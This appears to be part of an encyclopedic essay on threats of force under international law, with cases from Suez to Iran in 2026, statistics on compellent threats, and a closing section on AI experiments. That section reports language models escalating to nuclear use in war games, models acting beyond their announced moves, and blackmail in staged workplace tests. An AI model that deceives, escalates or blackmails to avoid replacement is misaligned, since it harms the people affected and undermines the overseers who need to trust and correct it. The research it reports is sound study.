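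The warnings had mixed results. No NATO country has openly joined the fighting, but President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, before Putin made any of these statements. Western governments supplied increasingly powerful weapons, but often after delays in which they discussed the risk of escalation, so the threats may have slowed their help. In November 2022, Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson, which Russia had declared its own territory six weeks earlier. This was what the September statement had most plainly warned against, but no nuclear strike followed.

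### American threats over Greenland

In January 2025, President Trump first raised the possibility of taking Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, by force. A year later, shortly after American forces had raided Venezuela, he said he would act on Greenland "whether they like it or not", and that if he could not make a deal "the easy way" he would do it "the hard way". He justified this by citing a danger from Russia and China in the Arctic.

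Schmitt and Bridgeman concluded in Just Security that the American statements about Greenland violated Article 2(4), whether or not an invasion followed. American officials had repeatedly indicated that they might use force if Denmark did not hand over the island, European governments were alarmed, and the raid on Venezuela had shown what American forces could do. Self-defence did not make the statements lawful, because Denmark had not attacked the United States, and a possible Russian or Chinese threat would not justify force against Denmark.

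Thomas Lee, a law professor who worked as a senior Pentagon lawyer in the first Trump administration, disagreed. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Greenland Gambit Bolsters NATO Mission, Avoids Illegal War* (2026), he argued that Trump's words were "just talk to bring NATO members to the table" and not a threat under the Charter. Lee accepted that an invasion would be illegal. But Trump had sent no carrier or amphibious groups to the North Atlantic, there seemed to be no build-up of American troops in Greenland, and Pentagon sources confirmed that nobody had asked them for an invasion plan.

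The lack of a military build-up is relevant, because a government that means to invade usually has to move ships first. The Pentagon's private plans are not, because Denmark could not see them. Several European states took Trump's words seriously enough to send small contingents to Greenland, so that an American attack would have involved them too. Calling the words bargaining does little to show that they weren't a threat, since threats of force are very often a form of bargaining and the Charter forbids them partly for that reason. Schmitt and Bridgeman have the better argument about the statements of January 2026. Trump's earlier refusals to rule out force are a closer call, because refusing to rule out force is weaker than promising to use it.

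At Davos on 21 January Trump said "I won't use force", and announced the outline of a future agreement after meeting NATO's secretary general. He also warned that if the allies refused him Greenland, "we will remember". Just Security's *Greenland Post-Davos* argues that renouncing force did not cure the earlier breaches of the Charter and of Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty. This is legally correct, since a state remains responsible for a wrongful act after it stops, although stopping is also the main thing the law requires of it.

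European leaders had responded with joint statements in support of Danish sovereignty. The Security Council could not act if the United States opposed it, and the North Atlantic Treaty gives no guidance on what to do when one ally threatens another, as Alemanno observed. *Greenland Post-Davos* recommended that the US Congress condemn the threats and cut off money for negotiations over the territory, but predicted that the president would almost surely refuse to comply.

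The dispute ended, at least for now, in a treaty that Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed in September 2026. It expands the American military role in Greenland. Trump claimed that it would give the United States "permanent control" over the island's security, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026). In the preamble, however, the three governments reaffirm Denmark's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. On 3 November Greenland's parliament approved the deal, which makes more American bases possible, AP (2026) reported.

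The Danish parliament ratified the security agreement by 109 votes to none, according to Gândul's *Parlamentul Danemarcei a ratificat un acord de securitate*. The Danish political scientist Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen told the press that he saw it as more a beginning than an end, because Washington could now ask for more influence over security policy and some of the island's strategic resources.

Schmitt and Bridgeman had argued that threats would make any cession of Greenland void. The September agreement is harder to challenge. It transfers no sovereignty, the parties signed it eight months after Trump had renounced force, and Denmark has not complained of coercion. It also builds on a 1951 treaty that already allowed American bases on the island. Trump did not get the territory he had demanded, but he got a larger military presence, and nobody can say how much of that Denmark would have granted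 without the threats.

### American threats against Iran

In early January 2026 Trump warned that if Iran killed peaceful protesters, the United States would "come to their rescue", and said it was "locked and loaded". Activists later counted more than 7,000 deaths. By the end of the month he was demanding a deal on Iran's nuclear programme and threatening an attack "far worse" than the American strikes of June 2025 if he did not get one. On 19 February he gave Iran ten to fifteen days to agree, while talks were in progress and a large American force was in the region.

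In Just Security, about a week before the war began, Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman concluded that the threats were unlawful whether the justification was Iran's nuclear programme or the rescue of protesters. A right to rescue the protesters would have required a doctrine that most states reject. Even Britain's version allows force only to relieve suffering, and Washington's concern with that had faded quickly. As for the nuclear programme, Iran had no nuclear weapon and had expressed no intention of attacking the United States. Trump himself said that the 2025 strikes had "decimated" its nuclear capability, and the talks offered an alternative to force.

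They added that any agreement Iran signed could be void. Article 52 sets a high bar, which they read as requiring pressure that leaves the victim no meaningful choice about the terms. They thought Iran's situation arguably met it, because Trump had tied the attack directly to a refusal. They also noted that the two governments could likely avoid the rule by adopting political commitments that were not legally binding, because there would then be no treaty to void.

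Iran told the UN secretary-general that it would respond "decisively and proportionately" to an attack and would treat American bases in the region as targets. Such a warning is much easier to defend than the threats that provoked it. Britain refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the strikes. The three lawyers held that the law required Britain to refuse, since a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful attack shares responsibility for it.

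The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, nine days into the period that Trump had set, so Iran did not get even ten days to comply. This gives the next target of such a deadline less reason to give way.

The United States sent the Security Council a letter relying on Article 51. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (18 March 2026) that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. By then the threat had become a war, and the unlawful threat itself received little separate attention.

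Threats continued after a ceasefire in April. On 11 June, while the two sides were exchanging strikes and negotiating through mediators, Trump threatened to hit Iran "very hard" and seize its main oil terminal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump threatens to hit Iran ‘very hard’, seize oil hub* (2026). Six days later he signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions on Iranian oil. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major American concession. The agreement also extended the April ceasefire by 60 days, according to Reuters' *US-Iran Deal to be Public Soon, Permanent Truce Still Pending* (2026).

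On timing alone, this looks like a case for Article 52, but that remedy would cancel the treaty, and Iran's complaint is that the United States didn't keep it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the state newspaper *Iran* in November that fighting had resumed only 15 days after the June deal, and he asked what use an agreement was if the other side broke it within two months. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman accused Washington of abandoning the accord, which expired in August (La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026)).

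The war was still going on at the start of December. Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and would maintain its naval blockade as long as necessary, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Iran's parliamentary speaker replied that if Iran could not export oil from the Persian Gulf, nobody else would.

Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war* (2026) reported that anger over the war and fuel prices was seen as a factor. But the voters were reacting to a costly war, and there is no sign that a successful threat would have bothered them.

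### Why enforcement is rare

Three explanations fit this record to different degrees. A permanent member of the Security Council may be able to veto any response. Governments may honestly doubt whether a statement or deployment was a threat. Or they may avoid condemning threats because they make threats themselves or depend on an ally that does.

| Case | Could the threatening side veto a response? | Was there real doubt that it was a threat? | Did likely critics rely on threats themselves? |
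|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Yes | Some, about what Bulganin was promising | Yes, Britain and France had just issued an ultimatum |
| Iraq, 1994 | No | Some, since it was based on troop movements | Yes, American forces were deterring Iraq |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | Yes | No | Yes, NATO's members made the threat together |
| North Korea, 2016–18 | Yes | Yes, about the bomber flight | Yes, South Korea and Japan depend on American deterrence |
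| Russia, since 2022 | Yes | Some, about the act and the target | Yes, NATO has its own nuclear deterrent |
| Greenland, 2025–26 | Yes | Some, about whether Trump was serious | Yes, Denmark's European allies rely on American protection |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes | Very little | Yes, Iran's neighbours host American forces |

The veto is the explanation with the most obvious support. The Security Council condemned only one of the seven threats, and that threat came from the only government that could not block the condemnation, either itself or through an ally. The veto also explains why the 2022 response to Russia came from the General Assembly and was not binding.

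The veto does not explain the Security Council's response to NATO's threat over Kosovo. The Council endorsed what the threat had achieved, and Russia's challenge to the bombing failed by twelve votes to three, so the NATO members on the Council did not need their vetoes. The veto also does not explain the General Assembly's silence about the threats against North Korea, since no state has a veto in the Assembly.

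Doubt over what counts as a threat matters most for the bomber flight and the talk about Greenland, where serious lawyers can disagree. But the Security Council condemned Iraq in 1994 on the evidence of troop movements alone, and nobody could have doubted what NATO meant in 1998 or what Trump meant when he set Iran a deadline. Uncertainty seldom stops governments that want to act, though it gives others an excuse not to.

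States' own reliance on threats is the hardest explanation to test, because it is present in every case in the table, including the one where the Council acted. It does help explain why governments condemn an opponent's threat but describe a similar one by an ally as firmness or deterrence. Kosovo supports this explanation best, although many governments tolerated NATO's threats because they wanted the killing to stop, and would have said so whatever their own defence policies were.

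Seven cases chosen for their prominence cannot show how often threats succeed, lead to war or draw a UN response. Six of them involve great powers, whose threats attract more attention than those of other states and who can more easily escape the consequences. A quiet threat that a small country gave in to at once would probably not appear on such a list.

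## What the statistics on threats show

To study more than the famous crises, political scientists have tried to list all the threats in a given period and tally how they ended. They reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about what belongs on the list.

### What each dataset counts

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) introduced the main dataset on threats meant to compel. An episode qualifies if one state explicitly demands that another make a material change and threatens military force if it refuses. Troop movements can convey the threat but not the demand. The dataset contains 210 episodes and, because some involved several states threatening together, 242 pairs of challenger and target.

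The dataset leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and threats meant to preserve the status quo. The last exclusion removes all nuclear deterrence. It also removes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet done so. Suriname's order to the oil rig, which a tribunal held to be a breach of the Charter, would probably be left out too, since the navy gave it to a private company's crew rather than a government.

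The Militarized Interstate Disputes data are older and much broader. They cover any "threat, display or use of military force short of war" that one state explicitly directs at another. They contain 1,881 disputes for 1918 to 2001, of which Sechser could match only 124 to his own episodes. Many of the rest are exchanges of fire between border guards or aircraft straying over a frontier, with no demand by either government. The compilers grade each dispute by its most serious military action, and a threat is the lowest grade. A threat followed by a mobilisation therefore appears as a display of force, so counting only the disputes graded as threats misses most of the threats that governments backed with action.

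Sturchler, a lawyer, compiled his catalogue to find out which threats states accept as lawful, so he examined incidents together with the reactions of other governments and the UN. He grouped them into open threats to extract concessions, demonstrations of force, and threats made in self-defence. His chapter *Demonstrations of force* covers cross-border displays of military capability that signal resolve. His catalogue is closer to Article 2(4) than Sechser's dataset is, because it includes defensive threats. Its weakness is that governments often say nothing about a threat, and silence is hard to interpret. Kleczkowska later used a stricter rule and counted an act only if a state or international organisation had called it a threat of force. This keeps the researcher's opinions out of the count, but it omits any threat that nobody reported.

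All these collections are likely to miss quiet threats that worked. Suppose an ambassador privately warns a neighbouring government that its new border post will be bombed, and the neighbour removes the post that night. No troops move, nobody complains to the UN and no newspaper reports it. More than 90% of Sechser's episodes are documented in a news source from the time, which suggests that his list depends heavily on publicity. The omission probably makes threats look less effective than they are, although private threats that the target ignored are missing as well.

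Archives can fill part of the gap by revealing threats that never reached the press. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. It covers only one country, however, and can include an unreported threat only if an official wrote it down and the archive released the document.

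### Whether threats became rarer after 1945

The number of recorded threats did not clearly fall. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, compared the years 1946–2001 with earlier history and found that states kept attempting compellence at the same rate as before, but that the success of these attempts dropped rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low.

In Sechser's data, whether threats seem to have become rarer after the Charter depends on which periods are compared. He records about 2.5 threats a year on average, but they come in clusters. There were 25 in 1920–24, when the new states of Eastern Europe were disputing their borders, and the highest five-year total came in 1935–39, when Germany and Japan were expanding. Almost any later period looks calm compared with the late 1930s. But the two quietest periods, with six threats combined, were the late 1920s, before the Charter, and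 the early 1950s, after it.

The number of states also grew. The UN's 51 members in 1945 could form 1,275 pairs, and its 189 members in 2001 could form 17,766. If the number of threats stayed about the same, the average pair of states threatened each other far less often. This per-pair rate exaggerates the improvement, since most of the new pairs were distant countries with nothing to fight over. But a threat made in 1995 was more likely to leave a public record than one made in 1925, so the true number of threats may have fallen while the recorded number did not. The data are compatible with a moderate decline in each state's readiness to make threats, but not with states largely giving them up once the Charter banned them.

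The states that wrote the rule are among those that made the most threats. Over the whole period, Japan appears most often as a challenger, with 28 threats, followed by the Soviet Union and Britain with 26 each and the United States with 21. Democracies made 36% of the threats, slightly more than their 32% share of the world's states over those years.

### How often compellent threats succeed

The targets complied fully in 87 of Sechser's 210 episodes, or 41%. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), a later analysis of the same data, counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force, which lowers the rate to a little over 30%. The Soviet demand in 1968 that Czechoslovakia reverse its reforms counts as a success only under the first definition, because Soviet troops had invaded before the Czechoslovak government gave in. The stricter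 definition is better for studying a ban on threats because it does not credit a threat with success when the target yielded to force.

Both figures are less reliable than they look. The dataset includes bluffs, as well as ultimatums that a government wanted rejected as a pretext for war. Sechser had good reason to include these, since a target cannot tell at the time which kind of threat it has received, but they lower the success rate. It is even harder to determine why a target complied. The rules exclude compliance that had other causes. The dataset still counts the Soviet threats to Britain and France over Suez as two successes, although historians tend to attribute Britain's retreat mainly to the run on the pound.

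Threats meant to deter appear to succeed somewhat more often than compellent threats. Sechser cites two studies of threats made to protect another state, which found success rates of 59% and 50%. He treats the comparison as tentative, and it may be weaker than he suggests. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies of this kind because it is hard to identify a deterrence success or to infer what the supposed attacker intended. A compellent threat is easier to judge, because the target has to do something it would probably not have done otherwise.

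Threats accompanied by a mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5% of the time for those without them. The show of force may not explain the difference, since governments may mobilise when they care most about the outcome. The archival study of American threats also casts doubt on the theory that costly signals of this kind persuade the target.

Challengers that outspent their targets on defence succeeded less often than the others, in 36% of episodes compared with 60%. Sechser's explanation is that targets have more reason to resist a powerful state because giving in invites further demands. Another explanation may be that weak states make threats only when they are fairly sure of winning.

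### Whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce

In Sechser and Fuhrmann's raw figures, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. The rate was 16% when only the challenger had nuclear weapons. After controlling for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force, they predict a 29% chance of success for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one, but the difference is not statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons neither help nor hinder compellence.

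They explain the result by the kind of demand compellence usually involves. A nuclear strike is of little use for freeing hostages or capturing a town intact, and it would do enormous diplomatic damage to the state that launched it. A state might accept that damage to defend its own survival, but hardly any would do so to reverse another government's policy. In 1968, for instance, American threats did not persuade North Korea to release the captured ship *Pueblo*, although North Korea had little to lose by complying.

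Two earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear-armed states tend to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig argued in 2013 that when both sides have them, the side with the larger arsenal usually does better, because it would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore take more risks.

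| Study | What it compares | What counts as success | Result for the stronger nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Explicit compellent threats | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | No advantage |
| Beardsley and Asal | States in international crises | Winning the crisis, even by force | Advantage over non-nuclear opponents |
| Kroenig | Pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises | Winning the crisis, even by force | Advantage for the larger arsenal |

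The first reason the studies disagree is their unit of analysis. Both earlier studies use the International Crisis Behavior data, in which a crisis requires a threat to a state's basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of these observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data count this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither state had demanded anything of the other.

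The second reason is that the datasets code outcomes differently. The crisis data list the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory because the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser's data list it as a failed threat because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Both descriptions are true, but only Sechser's shows whether the threat worked.

The third reason, selection, is the hardest to deal with. Nuclear powers might save their threats for especially difficult demands, which would make their weapons look less useful than they are. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, which they treat as the highest stakes, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands. This suggests that nuclear powers do not reserve threats for harder demands, though the stakes are a crude measure of how hard a demand is to accept.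 The result also held when they modelled the decision to make a threat together with its outcome. But if a weaker state gives way before anyone makes a demand, as Beardsley and Asal's argument about implicit leverage would predict, the case never enters the dataset, and no statistical model can fully correct for that.

The comparison also combines threats from different periods. All the nuclear challengers made their threats after 1945, when, according to Dziubinski's evidence, all compellence became less successful. Many of the non-nuclear challengers made theirs in the 1920s and 1930s. Sechser and Fuhrmann got similar results when they repeated their analysis using only the post-1945 period, which answers most of this objection.

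The data give weaker support to "no advantage" if readers take it to mean exactly none. They include only ten nuclear successes, from seven crises. With 10 successes in 49 attempts, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 11% to 34%, and the true uncertainty is greater because joint threats by allies are counted several times. The results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest handicap.

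The two camps are partly answering different questions. A state can win a crisis by refusing to give something up, and nuclear weapons may well help with that even if they do nothing for its demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann's question, whether nuclear weapons help a state win its demands, matters more for the Charter because most plainly illegal threats are attempts to take something. If nuclear weapons add little to such attempts, a nuclear power would lose little by renouncing compellent nuclear threats, though the finding does not show what it would lose by renouncing deterrence.

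Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help when the two sides had not already taken each other's weapons into account in the decision that started the crisis. If the target knew about the other side's arsenal and went ahead anyway, it learns nothing new from a reminder. Dan Reiter's recent book is more sceptical. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, he finds essentially no cases in which brinkmanship, deliberately running a shared risk of war, led to successful coercion.

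Sechser's dataset ends in 2001, so none of these percentages take in Russia's warnings over Ukraine or the American threats of 2026.

### Territory taken without a threat

States often threaten each other over land. In Sechser's data, 123 of the 210 episodes include a territorial demand. But the political scientist Dan Altman found that when states gain territory from each other, they mostly seize it suddenly and seldom get it by threatening the owner into giving it up. According to Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science research, he used a new dataset of land grabs between 1918 and 2016. He calls such a seizure a *fait accompli*, meaning that the state occupied or annexed the land without first making a public threat. This definition would presumably include seizures that followed a private threat, so he may understate the role of threats somewhat.

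Sechser's list deliberately omits these cases. When Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet in 1996 and warned each other to stay away, he classed the warnings as deterrent because by then each state was telling the other not to change the situation. Lawyers would see it differently, because under the International Court of Justice's 1996 test, a threat to defend illegally seized land is itself illegal, even if it sounds defensive.

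Altman's finding shows the limits of a rule against threats alone. A government that wants a border district can send an ultimatum, which gives the owner time to negotiate or call in allies, or it can occupy the district overnight. If the rule penalised only the ultimatum, governments would have a reason to choose occupation. The Charter avoids this by banning both. But the number of threats could still fall because governments had switched to seizing what they wanted, and a researcher who counted only threats would mistake that for progress.

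### Why the data cannot isolate the effect of Article 2(4)

Researchers cannot measure the effect of the ban on threats by comparing states subject to it with similar states that were not, because no such second group exists. The Charter bound nearly every state within a few decades. The few that stayed outside the UN for long, such as Switzerland and the two Koreas, were too unusual to represent the rest, and customary law bound them to the same ban.

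Comparing the years before and after 1945 doesn't isolate the Charter's effect, because the first nuclear weapons appeared within weeks of its signing. Sturchler describes how their spread then made reliance on threats seem a matter of survival. Nuclear weapons may have encouraged threats while the Charter discouraged them, and the two effects could have cancelled out to leave a flat trend. Or neither may have had much influence. Decolonisation and the new alliances also came in the same years, as did the defeat of Germany and Japan, which together made 40 of the threats in Sechser's data.

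The drop in successful compellence after 1945 is open to the same doubt. Targets may have resisted more because the law was on their side and other states would refuse to recognise gains made through threats, and also perhaps because a superpower supported them.

Even a perfect count of threats would not show how many were illegal. Sechser counts threats regardless of legality, so his data include the American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait, which the Security Council had backed with an authorisation to use force. These datasets would also miss any threat that a government considered but dropped because it was illegal. Finding such cases would require cabinet minutes and government lawyers' advice from each country.

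## Experiments on how AI models make and answer threats

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis between AI models, changing one condition at a time, whereas they cannot rerun a real one such as the Suez crisis without nuclear weapons. They can also read what each model wrote before it chose. The models in these experiments are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text in response to written instructions called prompts. An AI agent is an AI system, often built on such a model, that pursues goals by acting and dealing with others, with little human direction at each step. The experiments are weak evidence about governments, but they are the most direct evidence so far on how AI agents might use threats.

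### Simulated nuclear crises

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had language models run fictional nations in war games. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which each player led one of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

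On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

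In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts and shows of force. For each model, the table gives the share of games in which the model reached a given level and how often its actions matched its announcements.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Actions matching announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72–75% |
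| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 72–75% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other.

The figures for tactical use, meaning strikes with smaller battlefield weapons, may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne ranks the threat of a strategic strike above a tactical strike, and he appears to count every game in which a model reached a given level or higher. If so, a model that only threatened a strategic strike would count as having used nuclear weapons. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

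No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest option that models chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent moved to a less violent option only 25% of the time. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

That 25% is not comparable with the success rates that Sechser found for states. It combines threats with actual nuclear strikes, and an opponent that becomes less violent has not necessarily done what the other side demanded. The rules also discouraged concessions, because a side that chose a milder option than its opponent usually lost territory, whereas a government that gives up a disputed island may get peace and trade in return.

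But the rules do not explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, yet the side that was slowly losing territory never offered a concession.

Another reason the announcements are a limited test of threats is that each side saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, after the action it described. An announcement about the current turn therefore could not deter anyone and could only help the opponent judge whether to believe the next one. A model could still warn about later turns, and the game called for conditional statements of this kind.

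Claude used this to its advantage. At low levels of violence, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Some mismatches in the data may be accidents rather than deceit. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint to launch a surprise attack on the last turn of one game. But GPT-5.2 had announced a limited nuclear campaign and chosen one, and the accident rule then turned it into all-out war.

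Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' storylines. Still, a tester who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have judged it cautious.

### Asking models for a single recommendation

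Jensen and colleagues described a crisis to a model and asked what a named state should do. Unlike in Payne's game, no opponent responded. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times with the options in random order. The whole study, which also covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, produced about 380,000 responses.

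The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses about escalation, but nuclear threats in roughly 8% to 22%, depending on the model. This looks far more restrained than the behaviour in the simulated crises. Part of the difference arises because one study's rates are per answer and the other's are per game, and the games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in 56% of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference may arise because the simulated crises had an opponent that escalated and rules that rewarded escalation.

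The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of the differences between models in the simulated crises could therefore be due to chance, since there were only 21 games.

On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the states' real policies. In a small sample of explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. When the researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate rose for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek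 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

Neither study sorts threats by whether the threatened force would be lawful. Both count a warning that an invader will meet nuclear retaliation the same as a nuclear threat made to seize a province, although under the 1996 test the first may be lawful and the second unlawful. The results show how readily models make threats, so they can't establish how readily models would break a rule like the Charter's.

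### Surrogate goals

How an agent responds to threats matters as much as how readily it makes them, since there is little reason to make a threat that never works. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a designer can control that response.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted, and if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob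 is unharmed.

Alice is just as likely to get her way as before, so the arrangement doesn't harm her. But she must believe that the agent really has this goal. She also has no particular reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to yield to the harmful threat, but the researchers didn't test this refinement.

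They tried four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step method, in which the model detected a money-burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat and then responded to the rewritten version, each time in a separate conversation;
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

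The three-step method uses separate conversations so that the model making the decision receives only the ordinary threat. If that model had information that the threat was harmless, it might be less likely to give in.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money that the rumours would have cost the restaurant. A model that gives in to the rumour threat 60% of the time should give in to the burning threat equally often, so rates of 90% and 10% would both be failures. For each scenario, the researchers estimated these rates from 20 responses and squared the difference, then averaged the results across scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage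 points.

Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

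Every main scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a vow to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. This control was needed because a model that treated all threats alike would pass the main test. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method generally made models more likely to give in to pointless threats, while the simple prompt had mixed effects.

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, while some models seemed never to give in to any threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that models gave in to pointless threats because in human writing, someone who makes an odd threat usually has reason to think the target cares. They then told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. The experiment shows that designers can adjust an agent's response to threats, but it provides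 little evidence of how often an agent would give in without such instructions.

The main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that the researchers had usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The threats were fixed texts, so no live opponent decided which threat to make or whether to believe that the agent had a surrogate goal.

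### Blackmail in staged workplaces

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether models would turn against an organisation they were working for. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study, reproduces part of Anthropic's account. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. In the blackmail tests, a model could try to prevent an imminent event. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

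This kind of blackmail is a deterrent threat rather than a compellent one. Because Anthropic built a situation in which blackmail might help the model, the tests show that models can resort to it but don't measure how often they would in an ordinary office.

Threats may work less well on other AI agents. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested newer models and found that threats between agents had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception. The targets usually explicitly identified the threat and disregarded it.

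### Role-play, wording and real stakes

A model that threatens nuclear war in a game may only be playing its assigned role. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", it was partly following this description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good reason to doubt that the roles explain the differences between models, but it does not show that any of them would behave this way without a role.

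Small changes in wording can also change what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues did not control for this, and they note that it could bias the results in either direction. A model that detects a test might behave better because it was trained to be careful, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

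Real stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in experiments. In the simulated crises, models remembered recent turns and major betrayals, so they could build a reputation within a game, but losing had no consequences for them outside the game. An agent that manages its owner's money and deals with the same partners for years might concede more to keep a valuable relationship. It might also refuse every demand, or carry out a threat it would rather drop, so that others take it seriously next time.

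## What the record implies for a ban on threats among AI agents

AI agents that work for different owners will sometimes have conflicting goals and will have to bargain. They can bargain better if they have good reason to believe each other's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a commitment as an agent binding itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes impossible or leaves it worse off. Software may be unusually good at making commitments. For example, a developer could build an AI system that reliably erases a secret on request, which a person cannot do.

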